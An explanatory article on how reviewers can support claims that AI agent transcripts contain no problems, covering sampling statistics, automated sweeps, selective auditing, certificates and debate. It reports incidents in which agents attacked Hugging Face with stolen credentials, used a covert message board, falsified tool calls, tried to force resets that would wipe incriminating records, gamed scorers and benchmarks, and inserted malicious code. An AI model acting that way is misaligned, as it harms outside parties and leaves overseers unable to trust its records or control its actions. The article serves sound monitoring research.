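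An accidental bias in the sample has no such benefit. In the tapeworm survey, hunters volunteered the samples, mostly from the south of the country, where the animals are most numerous. Companies also use convenience samples. Anthropic's February monitoring excluded a small minority of employees who had opted out, for instance because they worked with private user data, and a clean result from everyone else's sessions is poor evidence about theirs.

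### Certifying a document search

Lawyers who must hand over every relevant document in a lawsuit have a related problem, except that they know relevant documents exist. Software ranks the collection, people read from the top, and the ranking improves as they go. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) gives two rules for when to stop reading. One of them guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the review has found a target share of the relevant documents.

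That rule resembles seeding. Before the review, somebody marks the relevant documents in a random sample, and the team then tracks how many of those the ranked review has reached. With 14 marked documents and a target of 80%, the team must continue until the review has reached all 14, because a review that had found only 80% of the relevant documents would reach all 14 with probability 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%.

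These test cases come from the actual collection, so there is no doubt that they are realistic. Transcript reviewers can seldom get test cases this way because real problems are too rare. At a prevalence of 1%, finding 14 of them by random sampling takes about 1,400 transcripts. At 1 in 10,000, it takes about 140,000, which is more than most developers could review. The legal standard is also lower. A lawyer who produces 80% of the relevant emails may have done enough, but a review that may have missed one attack in five doesn't justify the claim that there were no attacks.

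### When the reviewer decides what to read next

Every sample size given so far depends on a plan fixed in advance, but reviewers rarely work that way. They look at a few transcripts, follow up whatever seems odd, and stop when they feel satisfied. This can invalidate the statistics even when every reading is sound.

A monitor that detects 80% of seeded problems has about a 1% chance of detecting the first twenty in a row. But a tester who keeps adding problems until the monitor detects twenty in a row will eventually succeed, after about 430 problems on average. Reporting only the last twenty would suggest a lower bound of 86% on the detection rate, which is above the true rate of 80%.

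*Anytime-valid* methods avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets. The reviewer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the statement that at least 1% of transcripts contain a problem. Each randomly drawn transcript multiplies the money by 1/0.99 if it is clean and loses all of it if it contains a problem. If the statement is true, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the money *ever* reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The reviewer can therefore check the total after every transcript and stop once it reaches 20 units, which takes 299 clean transcripts, the same number as before.

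A more cautious bet can leave the reviewer with some money after a problem is found. Suppose each clean transcript multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99 and each problem divides it by five. The reviewer then needs 373 clean transcripts if no problems turn up, and 573 if one does. The reviewer doesn't have to decide beforehand how many transcripts to read or what to do if a first problem appears.

Choosing *which* transcripts to read is harder to account for. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) study an auditor who searches for weak spots, which are groups of inputs on which a system scores below a threshold. They test two statements, that no sufficiently large group is a weak spot and that this auditor's way of searching will eventually settle on a weak spot. Rejecting the first shows that the system has a weak spot, while rejecting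 the second shows only that the system has passed this particular audit.

A clean review shows that a system has no weak spot only if the auditor is good enough to find any that exists, given enough time. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, auditors with a fixed plan often passed systems that had a weak spot. The researchers call these passes mathematically correct but easy to misread as evidence of robustness. Better auditors also needed more observations to pass a sound system, because finding nothing is more surprising when the auditor is skilled.

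Zhou and colleagues prove a form of the familiar asymmetry between finding a failure and ruling one out. An auditor may declare a failure at any moment, and one who already knew where the weak spot was did so after 15 to 25 observations. But until the auditor has used up a budget set in advance, no valid procedure can pass a sound system more often than it is allowed to pass a flawed one, which was 5% of the time in their experiments.

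Their weak spots were groups making up at least 5% of all inputs, so the method doesn't certify the absence of a single act of sabotage in ten thousand runs. For that case, a reviewer with 1,000 readings could use 700 to follow suspicions and 300 on transcripts drawn at random beforehand. The 700 are more likely to turn up a problem. If neither set does, the 300 still support the claim that fewer than 1% of runs contain a problem the reviewer would recognise, even if the suspicions were badly chosen.

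## A real case: the review of 1,300 transcripts after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. Its designers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave each other messages in the storage area of an internal software repository. They used this message board to look for ways to cheat the program that scored them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the scoring worked. Hugging Face's disclosure, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials.

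Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI let them use its models for free, a contribution worth roughly $400,000, and they had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, do most of the reading.

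They had little choice, because many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens each. OpenAI withheld the exact figures, but if the average were 3 million, the collection would hold 3.9 billion tokens, and one person would need about a century of full-time work to read it once. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, so one pass would take about ten minutes. At the $5 per million tokens assumed earlier, $400,000 would pay for about twenty passes.

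### Which transcripts to read

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems, so they contained plenty of examples of the attack. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those.

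OpenAI searched again and found six of the fifteen, then repeated the test with about 300 attack messages. It concluded that the 285 transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. A claim that "no agent did X" based on these transcripts would have rested on less than a third of what the agents did.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It took the ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 for the two models known to be involved, and selected every one that contained the name of the board's storage area followed by the two letters that began agents' messages. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

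The rule is easy to check and doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what an attack looks like, but it misses agents that never touched the main board. Some agents also communicated through other parts of the repository, outside services and datasets on Hugging Face. The investigators' scans suggested that these channels carried a small minority of the traffic, but nearly every transcript they scanned came from an agent that had used the main board.

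### How much of the activity the transcripts held

The investigators repeated the tracing test on the larger set with 100 new messages. For 93 of them, an analysis agent found the exact action that wrote the message. It attributed six more to agents in the set without finding the action, and found no writer for the last one. The published breakdown adds up to 101, but the error is too small to matter. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of it.

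A sample of 100 supports slightly weaker statements. The 95% lower bound, calculated as for seeded problems, is 95.3% for the agents and about 87% for the recorded activity. But a failed trace may only mean that the analysis agent searched badly, as happened with the first set. Such failures make the transcripts look less complete than they are.

The six partial matches show how activity went missing. Some messages appeared on the board between half an hour and three and a half hours after their writer's transcript ended. Two came from an agent whose *container*, the isolated environment it worked in, had been reset to an earlier state. The reset erased part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it, but the messages stayed on the board. The agent later noted in its reasoning that it saw messages it did not remember sending.

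If 7% of the writing actions are missing, that affects over 4,000 of the roughly 63,000 messages that weren't files. The text of those messages survives, but the reasoning and commands around them do not. The gaps may not be random. Some agents hoped to trigger a reset to wipe incriminating parts of their record, and the investigators saw weak circumstantial evidence that agents' tampering experiments had caused some of the resets. If so, the missing stretches would be more likely than average to contain what a reviewer was looking for.

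The test also depends on the board being intact. If an agent was missing from the transcripts and somebody had deleted its messages from the board, sampling the remaining messages could not reveal that agent.

### Twelve sweeps and a thousand pages

The investigators searched the transcripts in twelve *sweeps*, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or communicating outside the main board. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in pieces small enough for its context window. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked up some of the surrounding text and wrote a report. The investigators read these reports and some passages from the transcripts, usually ones an analysis agent had pointed out.

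A problem therefore had to pass several rounds of selection before a person saw it. One sweep looked for agents that had altered their own records, and follow-up work on its results identified 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had falsified some of its tool calls. But the sweep missed several cases that the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. An earlier sweep for deception had not detected this behaviour at all.

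The investigators do not report how many known cases the sweep caught and how many it missed, counts that would have given a rough detection probability. They say only that the true share of altered transcripts is probably somewhat higher than 7%.

The estimate also depended on how a problem was defined. The classifier found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Under looser criteria, which also covered some other ways of tampering with the scorer, the figure was about 50%. A search for agents that considered alerting a human overcounted them, since only three to six of its ten hits were real.

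The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, reading a thousand pages once takes 33 hours, a large part of six days even when three people share the work. The reports were often hard to follow and often did not highlight the most important findings. For at least two of the twelve sweeps, on joint projects and on team structures, the investigators had no time to read and use much of the analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol had searched every transcript for these behaviours, but the search is of little use to a reader of the final report if nobody examined the results.

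The analysis was also hard to check. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

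GPT-5.6 Sol, which analyzed the transcripts, also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. A reviewer from a different model family, or a larger share of passages chosen at random for people to read, would have reduced this worry.

### What the investigators found and did not find

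Each of the 96 altered transcripts contains its own evidence, so the main positive findings don't depend on the search having found every case. Wijk and colleagues usually word the negative findings, which depend on everything described so far, as things they "did not see" or "cannot rule out".

| Negative finding | Material searched | What the search could have missed | Indirect argument |
|---|---|---|---|
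| No agent falsified its tool calls subtly or on a large scale | All transcripts | Falsification good enough to be invisible | Cases of intermediate severity would have turned up |
| No agent rewrote earlier parts of its transcript | All transcripts, up to July 13 | A successful edit, or one lost in a reset | Agents kept trying and failing |
| No agent deleted or edited messages on the board | All transcripts, up to July 13 | Changes made before OpenAI copied the board on July 20 | Known attempts failed, and agents had little reason to try |
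| No strong attempts to deceive people | All transcripts, after two smaller sweeps | A handful of clear cases | OpenAI's researchers had the same impression |
| No critical steps between June 26 and July 6 | One transcript | Almost anything, since a wipe on July 6 had erased the earlier messages | OpenAI's assurance |

#### Would partial attempts have left traces?

Perfect falsification leaves nothing in the transcript to find, and the argument in the first row is meant to address this problem. The falsified tool calls that the investigators saw were small, obvious tests. The investigators think it is a large step from these to falsification that hides itself, and they expect that agents who had taken that step would have left some intermediate cases.

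The strength of this argument depends on how many such cases there would have been and how likely the sweep was to detect each one. Suppose it had a 30% chance of detecting each case, independently of the others. If successful falsification would have left ten intermediate cases, the chance of detecting at least one is 97%, so finding none is strong evidence. If it would have left only two, the chance is 51%, and finding none is much weaker evidence.

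The agents' habits suggest that they would have had trouble reaching a much more advanced method without leaving many traces. They developed their methods over several days, announced progress on the board and copied each other's results. At least 30 had altered some part of their record by the end of July 9, and some experiments appear to have ended the run of the agent that tried them.

A single agent might not leave one. At least three agents seem to have falsified tool calls before the first widely shared method appeared, and two of them apparently never posted usable instructions. Another agent considered keeping a different discovery off the board until it had used it. The sweep's misses may also be correlated. The investigators think it overlooked known cases mostly because the falsification was complicated and ran in the background, and more advanced versions would probably be even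 harder to recognise.

The argument makes widespread falsification unlikely, but it is weak evidence against one capable agent that did not share its method. The investigators could have strengthened the argument with fairly little effort by searching the board thoroughly for announcements of success, but they say they did not.

#### The other arguments

A similar argument applies to rewriting earlier parts of a transcript. Agents on the board put a lot of effort into triggering resets, which would have erased recent activity, and failed many times. The investigators are "relatively confident" that none succeeded by July 13. This seems reasonable, because the board was a second record that a reset did not erase. If an agent had announced its plan there beforehand, the announcement would have survived the reset, and the other agents would have noticed the result. The investigators' confidence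 does not cover the period after July 13, because OpenAI reports that agents then broke into more of its infrastructure.

That later break-in matters more for the third row. By July 19, agents had administrator access to the system that held the board, and OpenAI made its copy a day later. The investigators saw failures only in earlier transcripts, when agents had fewer powers. The remaining argument is that agents had little reason to delete messages. This is plausible, since the messages were useful to them, but it rests on a judgement about motives.

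The finding about deceiving people relies heavily on what agents wrote in their reasoning, which is limited evidence. After the break-ins by its Claude models, Anthropic first reported that the models had apparently believed their targets were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what a model said it believed. OpenAI's researchers agreed with the finding about deception, but this adds little independent support because they had studied the same incident and were still doing their own search for severe deception.

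The investigators saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, but they checked only 10 to 30 random transcripts from the first set for this. Even with an error-free classifier, finding no such case in 30 transcripts is compatible with nearly 10% of the transcripts in that set having one, and finding none in 10 is compatible with about 26%.

### A smaller review in the UK

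In the same month, agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of cybersecurity tests across seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on. The behaviour began on July 25, and the institute noticed it on July 28, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found that it had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

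Over the following days, they reviewed all 122 runs, "combining automated transcript scanning with expert manual analysis". They found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In its account, the institute does not say how many transcripts a person read in full. Staff could at least have opened all 122, which was impossible with 1,300 transcripts in six days. But a single run can be long. A timeline from the institute's technical report, which the software developer Willison (2026) describes in a blog post, covers 34.5 hours of one agent's activity.

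The institute's main negative conclusion is that its investigation "has not identified any resulting real-world harm". Transcripts alone can't establish that no harm occurred, because harm happens to people outside the record. The institute also worked with GitHub, the website where the agent had acted, and contacted other affected parties. It could still have missed harm to someone neither the transcripts nor GitHub identified.

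The conclusion also depends on what counts as harm. According to the report that Willison quotes, a suspicious member of the public tested the malicious code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI acknowledges that some actions had a limited real-world effect in contained circumstances. A stricter reader might call that harm and reject the conclusion without disputing any of the facts.

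### How investigators word an absence

"We did not see X" reports the outcome of a search, and it is true however poor the search was. "We cannot rule out X" means the search could have missed X, but the chance of X could be one in three or one in a million. "X is unlikely" gives the investigator's own judgement of that chance. Wijk and colleagues use all three. For example, they call it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, and add that they can't rule it out. The two statements together tell a reader more than either would alone, particularly because Wijk and colleagues also describe what they searched.

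The review's wording is not always so careful. One heading states flatly that agents did not attempt to notify humans, but this rests on a single sweep by the same unreliable classifier. The claim is probably true, but the evidence for it is no better than for some of the hedged findings. An easy second check would be to ask staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face whether they received a warning, which could reveal any that got through.

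Other reviews use different wording again:

| Review | Transcripts | How they were read | Negative conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 | AI agents searched all, people read selected passages | Mostly "did not see" and "cannot rule out" |
| AISI's incident review | 122 | Software scans and expert analysis, in unstated proportions | "has not identified" any harm |
| Anthropic's study of its incidents | 7 | Close analysis of six, a preliminary look at one | "at no point" did Claude try to coordinate with other agents |
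| Anthropic's wider search | About 481 million | Software screened all, Claude reviewed 9.2 million | No other cases "of similar or worse severity" |

An unqualified "at no point" is easiest to defend in a study of seven runs, because analysts can examine each run closely and name the behaviour they looked for. For the 481 million transcripts, Anthropic limits its claim to cases at least as severe as the known ones, so the search may have found milder cases without making the claim false.

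AISI also writes that there is "no clear indication" of similar activity outside testing, but it doesn't mention a search, so a reader can't tell whether anyone looked. It is more specific about its own past tests, which it is auditing for behaviour it may have overlooked. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had by then scanned about 40,000 old transcripts containing close to four million messages. That is more than 300 times as many transcripts as in the incident review, so people can have read only a small part of them.

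## Ways to make an absence claim cheaper

Wijk and colleagues had about $400,000 worth of free model use, which few reviewers can expect. A developer with less money can have the monitor read fewer steps, restrict the agent so that fewer steps matter, or use a second AI to look for problems and report only what it finds. Each method replaces some of the reading with an assumption, so anyone who doubts the assumption can also doubt the absence claim.

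### Reading only selected steps

In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) use a filter that takes little compute to decide when to run a monitor that takes much more. Before the agent takes an action, software checks it against fixed rules. Some rules match a single action, such as a shell command containing certain words. Others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and later sending something out. If a rule matches, a language model reads the agent's recent record and judges the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run.

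The model that judged the actions, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also wrote the rules. It started from a single rule that selected every action able to change something or send information out. Over five rounds it then revised the rules and the monitor's instructions, using examples of missed problems and false alarms. Zhang and colleagues kept a revision only if it raised this score:

detection rate − false alarm rate − 0.1 × (token cost / original token cost)

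The score puts a price on detection, because saving half of the original tokens counts as much as 5 percentage points of detection.

The final test used 149 runs of office tasks, 81 of them unsafe:

| | Every action audited | Original rule | Tuned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs detected | 81.5% | 37.0% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs flagged | 11.8% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| Audits per run | 8.15 | 6.64 | 2.33 |
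| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 34,000 | 14,600 |

Selective auditing with the tuned rules used 69% fewer tokens than full auditing and detected 59 unsafe runs instead of 66. It missed ten unsafe runs that full auditing caught, and caught three that full auditing missed. In five of the ten, the rules skipped the decisive action: a software upgrade, a call made through Python code, a final report, and two clicks in a browser. The record identified the clicks only by element number, so no rule could depend on what the agent had clicked.

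In the other five runs, the monitor read the relevant actions but judged them too mildly or gave too few suspicious verdicts. With fewer audits, it has fewer chances to give the three suspicious verdicts needed for detection. If only malicious verdicts count, full auditing detects 61.7% and selective auditing 63.0%, so much of the loss seems to come from the rule for combining verdicts. But the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because tuning also changed the monitor's instructions.

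The 72.8% also includes 14 runs that the monitor flagged only because the model provider's safeguards refused to process them. Without those runs, the figure could be as low as 55.6%. Treating a refusal as a flag is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't point the reviewer to any evidence in the transcript.

The detection probability can't exceed the chance that the selection includes the problem. If the skipped action was the only evidence in those five runs, even a perfect monitor that saw only what these rules select would have detected 76 of the 81 unsafe runs, or 94%. A clean result therefore can't support a claim about kinds of action that no rule selects.

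Whether the token savings justify using the filter depends on the claim. For a single run with a 10% prior chance of a problem, a clean full audit lowers that chance to 2.0% and a clean selective audit to 2.9%. But 1,000 full audits use as many tokens as about 3,270 selective ones. If 1% of runs contain a problem, the full audits find about 8 problems and the selective ones about 24. A developer searching for problems in a large collection should therefore use the filter, but the full audit is probably better for vouching for a particular run.

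### Scheduling checks while agents work together

When several agents build on each other's work, an early error can spread, so the timing of checks matters too. A single check at the end gives the monitor a long record to read, and checking every message takes a lot of work. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead places a limited number of checks during the run.

The scheduler takes a map of which messages and results depend on which earlier ones, and a budget, such as checks on 40% of the candidates. Each item's weight is the number of rounds since a monitor last checked the agent that produced it, multiplied by the number of items that depend on it (counting itself). An item's *exposure* is its own weight plus the weights of all the unchecked items behind it. The scheduler repeatedly adds whichever check lowers the total exposure most.

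Suppose five messages form a chain, each building on the one before, and all the agents had a check one round ago. The weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. With no checks, the exposures are 5, 9, 12, 14 and 15, a total of 55. A check on the second message removes the first two weights from every later exposure and lowers the total to 28. A check on the third would lower it only to 31, so the scheduler picks the second.

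At each check, the monitor reads everything since the previous check, including messages the scheduler didn't pick. It always checks the final result. In the chain, checks on the second and fifth messages therefore cover all five in two short readings.

Wang and colleagues made a fifth of the agents malicious and measured how well each group still did its task. On a set of coordination puzzles, the average score fell from 0.82 to 0.44 with the malicious agents and returned to 0.82 when BRA-Audit was added. Across the tests, BRA-Audit used 17.2% to 40.6% fewer tokens than the two alternatives that used the most, though those two mostly scored slightly higher. Some other methods used fewer tokens than BRA-Audit but recovered less of the lost performance.

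With targeted checks on 40% of candidates, the agents answered 86% of a set of logic questions correctly, compared with 82% with the same number of checks placed at random. Checking every candidate raised accuracy to 89%, but it used 38% more tokens and raised false alarms on clean runs from 4.7% to 12%.

These scores measure whether the agents still reached good answers, not the chance of detecting a problem. The weights also favour errors that spread. If an agent sends a file to an outside address, it may produce nothing that the other agents build on, so the action gets little weight and may never be checked. BRA-Audit is therefore better suited to showing that no serious error fed into the final result than to showing that no agent did anything unauthorised.

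### Searching many transcripts in groups

Some problems are spread over several transcripts. A user might ask for a file-encrypting script in one conversation and a page demanding payment in another. Each could have an innocent purpose, but together they make ransomware.

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, describes Meerkat, a system for finding such combinations. The user supplies a collection of transcripts and describes the forbidden behaviour in ordinary language. Software sorts similar transcripts into small groups within larger ones. An AI agent then explores the groups, looks harder at the suspicious ones and gives every transcript a score. Its verdict on the collection is pass, fail or inconclusive. The agent saves effort by spending little time on large groups of ordinary work.

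In the misuse tests, six transcripts in each collection of roughly 120 or 600 came from one attack. Stein and colleagues measured *average precision*, which is 1 if all six rank above every harmless transcript and about 0.01 if 600 transcripts are ranked at random. On the larger biology collections, Meerkat reached 0.142 with the model Qwen3.5, while a monitor that read each transcript separately scored close to zero. That is a real improvement, but a reviewer working down Meerkat's ranking would still open many harmless transcripts. All the methods did worse on the larger misuse collections.

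Results also varied between attempts, so a single "pass" on a hard collection would be weak evidence of absence. On one such collection, Meerkat ranked the transcripts better than chance in one of ten attempts at the lowest reasoning effort and in five of ten at the highest, which used 13 times as many reasoning tokens.

Meerkat is more convincing as a way to find problems. It examined 364 transcripts from the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public ranking of coding agents, and found that the entry's developers had slipped correct answers to the agent. Replacing the affected results with those of the next-best entry using the same model would move the top entry from first place to 14th. On CyBench, a set of security puzzles, Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, about four times as many cases as earlier audits. Those audits had missed most of the cheating, and Meerkat's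 count is also only a minimum.

### Connecting distant steps

Sorting by similarity helps only if the related pieces resemble each other. Another approach is to follow an explicit link, such as a file that one agent writes and another reads.

Pilditch and colleagues' run of almost 13 million tokens involved 131 agent sessions, which form 8,515 possible pairs. Their software matched each recorded file read with earlier writes to that file by another session and found 922 such links, two thirds of them in the folder that held the manuscript. A reviewer looking for a harmful handover can start from these links instead of comparing every pair of sessions.

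The links don't cover every handover. The software missed some files that agents reached through shell commands, as well as messages they sent each other directly. It also couldn't determine the purpose of 558 of the 922 links. The list can therefore support a claim about recorded file exchanges, but not the claim that no two agents combined their work in a forbidden way. The sequence rules in Zhang and colleagues' filter have a similar limit, since someone has to anticipate a sequence before a rule can match it.

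### Leaving less to search

A developer can also restrict the agent before the run starts. If the agent can take some kinds of action only through one channel, and that channel has a complete log, a reviewer needs to read only the log to rule out those actions.

Suppose the claim in the running example of 100 segments is that the agent sent no confidential data outside the company. The developer blocks all network access except through a gateway that the agent can't alter. The gateway numbers every call and stores its full contents. During the run, the agent makes 40 calls of about 500 tokens each.

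The reviewer confirms that calls 1 to 40 are all present, then reads them. They total 20,000 tokens, which takes about an hour to read instead of 50 hours. If the reviewer notices 70% of problems in one reading, the detection probability is 70%, compared with less than 2% for the same hour spent on random parts of the transcript. False alarms also fall. With a 1% false alarm rate per item, a clean run has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm among 40 calls, compared with 63% among 100 segments.

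The claim is also much narrower. It says nothing about whether the agent:

- deleted files or rewrote tests inside its own environment
- lied to the user in its final report
- tried to send data by a route that the block stopped

A reviewer may still need to go back to the transcript to judge some of the 40 calls. The agent could have disguised confidential data as an ordinary search query, or sent an address that belongs to a different customer.

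The method also depends on the block working, and isolation failed in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents described earlier. "There is no other way out" is itself an absence claim, but it is about how a system is configured rather than everything an agent did. A developer can test that configuration once and rely on the result for many runs, as long as the configuration stays the same. If 200 hours of testing cover 1,000 runs, that is 12 minutes of testing per run.

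### Certificates of absence

Two neighbouring entries in an alphabetical list can prove that a name is missing. With some cryptography, a sceptic can check this without seeing the rest of the list.

The keeper of the list computes a short fingerprint, or *hash*, of each entry. It then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the *root*. Changing any entry would change the root. If the keeper publishes the root, it can later prove which entry is at a given position by supplying the entry and the few hashes needed to recompute the root.

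Suppose the list holds 1,024 changed files and the question is whether `test_dates.py` is among them. The keeper shows `test_cache.py` at position 412 and `test_email.py` at position 413. Each entry needs ten hashes of 32 bytes, so the proof for both takes 640 bytes, plus the names. Doubling the list adds one hash to each entry's proof.

Someone still has to check, or trust, that the list is complete and in order. The proof also covers only that exact name, so an agent might still have changed the file through a shortcut with another name.

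#### A certificate for ordinary text

Most questions about a transcript can't be answered by consulting a sorted list. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a certificate for text that a language model has to read page by page, and uses it to show that an agent failed to do something it was required to do.

In one of their examples, the user tells the agents to approve only suppliers whose eligibility they have verified. A planning agent notes that it is assuming a supplier is eligible because it can't verify this. A purchasing agent approves the supplier anyway, and the approval is still active at the final checkpoint. The agents broke the rule unless something later corrected the approval, so the system has to establish that no correction occurred.

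A language model reads each page of the record and reports whether it contains a valid correction. Fixed software then issues a certificate only if:

- the reviews cover every event in the record
- each page has a completed review with a negative answer
- the record contains the event that marks the deadline

The four events fit on one page, so one negative review is enough, and the verdict is a violation. If the system changes the number of completed reviews from one to zero, the certificate becomes invalid and the verdict changes to "undetermined", so an unfinished search can't be mistaken for one that found nothing.

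The certificate makes it quicker to check that a search covered every segment, but it doesn't reduce the work of the search itself. If each segment in the running example were a page, the model would still have to read all 100. A sceptical colleague could then quickly confirm that no page went unread, but would have to reread a page to check whether its negative answer is correct.

A valid certificate is also harder to obtain for a longer record. If the model wrongly flags a correction on 1% of pages, a 100-page record with no corrections gets a negative answer on every page only 37% of the time. If the model overlooks a real correction, the system can issue a false certificate.

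This certificate supports an *accusation*, because it shows that the required correction is absent. A developer could use the same format to clear an agent by asking whether each page contains an unauthorised action. That would work for problems that fit on one page, but not for those that arise from a combination of actions across pages. Yu and colleagues also warn that reading all the supplied text doesn't show that the record captured every channel.

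Their complete system, which includes this certificate, gave the correct verdict on 87.1% of 720 runs. In a separate test, they removed confirmations and other evidence from the records, and accuracy fell to 66.1%. The system then answered "no violation" in 25 of 76 cases where the remaining evidence didn't settle whether a violation had occurred. Strict rules for combining answers evidently don't prevent unsupported "no violation" verdicts if the model misreads the record.

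### Rewarding a critic for finding the problem

A judge can avoid reading the whole transcript by asking one AI to claim that the run is clean and rewarding another, the critic, for proving it wrong. If the critic points to segment 62, the judge reads segment 62. This replaces the open question of whether the transcript contains no problems with a series of questions about whether a particular passage shows one.

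The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes training two AIs to argue opposite sides before a human judge, with a reward for winning. Its central claim is that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The full case for an answer may branch into more arguments than anyone can read, but the debaters follow only one branch. If each picks its best argument at every turn, the outcome of that branch is evidence about all the others.

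Irving and colleagues tried this with a classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. The agents couldn't misreport a pixel, and Irving and colleagues stress that debate works only if debaters can't lie about what they reveal. The judge of a transcript therefore has to see the actual segment, from a record that neither debater controls.

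#### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the judge has to look at. In their cross-examination method, one debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other either accepts it or points to one faulty step.

Suppose a run has 128 segments. The defender marks each pair of neighbouring segments as clean or not, then each pair of pairs, and so on up to the whole run, which takes 127 marks. If segment 62 contains a witness and the defender still calls the run clean, either the mark for segments 61 and 62 is wrong or a higher mark contradicts the ones below it. The critic names the faulty mark, and the judge checks it against the two items directly beneath it.

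Naming one of 127 marks takes 7 bits, and checking it takes 3 more. In general, the judge needs about log₂(number of steps) + 3 bits. Without debaters, the judge would need the status of all 128 segments to confirm that the run is clean. Doubling the transcript doubles that work but adds only one bit to the debate. At worst the judge reads two segments in full, or about an hour of text.

The critic still has to search the entire run, but the human judge, whose time is expensive, does very little, and false alarms no longer accumulate for them. In a clean run of 1,000 segments, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate flags about ten harmless segments for a person to check. A critic who may make only one accusation gives the judge one disputed point to check, however long the run is.

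#### What the critic's silence means

When a critic accepts a run as clean, the judge learns something only to the extent that the critic would have found and reported a problem if there were one. The proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues takes for granted that it would, since it assumes debaters with unlimited abilities. For a real critic, the earlier formula for clean reviews applies. If the prior chance of a problem is 10%, a clean review from a critic that reports 90% of problems lowers that chance to 1.1%, while one from a critic that reports 10% of problems lowers it only to 9.1%.

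A later paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), weakens the assumption about ability, since its honest debater needs only enough computing power to carry out the task once. That helps when every step is clear enough to check, because a false account must then contain at least one wrong step.

It helps less when a dishonest debater divides a claim into many plausible parts and hides the error among them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) discusses this problem of *obfuscated arguments*, which are false but which nobody can refute efficiently. A critic might be fairly sure that a long statistical analysis is unsound but unable to say where. If the rules required a specific passage, the critic would lose or stay silent.

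*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a form of debate in which the critic can express doubt without locating the error. One debater divides the claim into parts, and the critic estimates the probability that each part is true. The first debater then contests one of those estimates, and the debate moves to that part. An honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one, provided that small errors in the estimates don't greatly change the overall answer.

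That condition is hard to meet for an absence claim about a long run, because the claim is false if any one part of it is false. The estimates would have to be extremely precise, since an error of half a percentage point in each of 100 independent segments could turn a zero chance of a problem into 39%.

The critic's reward also affects how much evidence its silence provides. Suppose the critic gains one point for a correct accusation and loses *k* points for a wrong one. An accusation then gains points on average only if its chance of being right exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). When *k* = 1, this cutoff is 50%, so a critic that follows its reward says nothing about a passage it considers 40% likely to be a problem. Cutting *k* to 1/19 lowers the cutoff to 5%. The judge then has more false accusations to read, but the critic's silence is stronger evidence that a passage has no problem.

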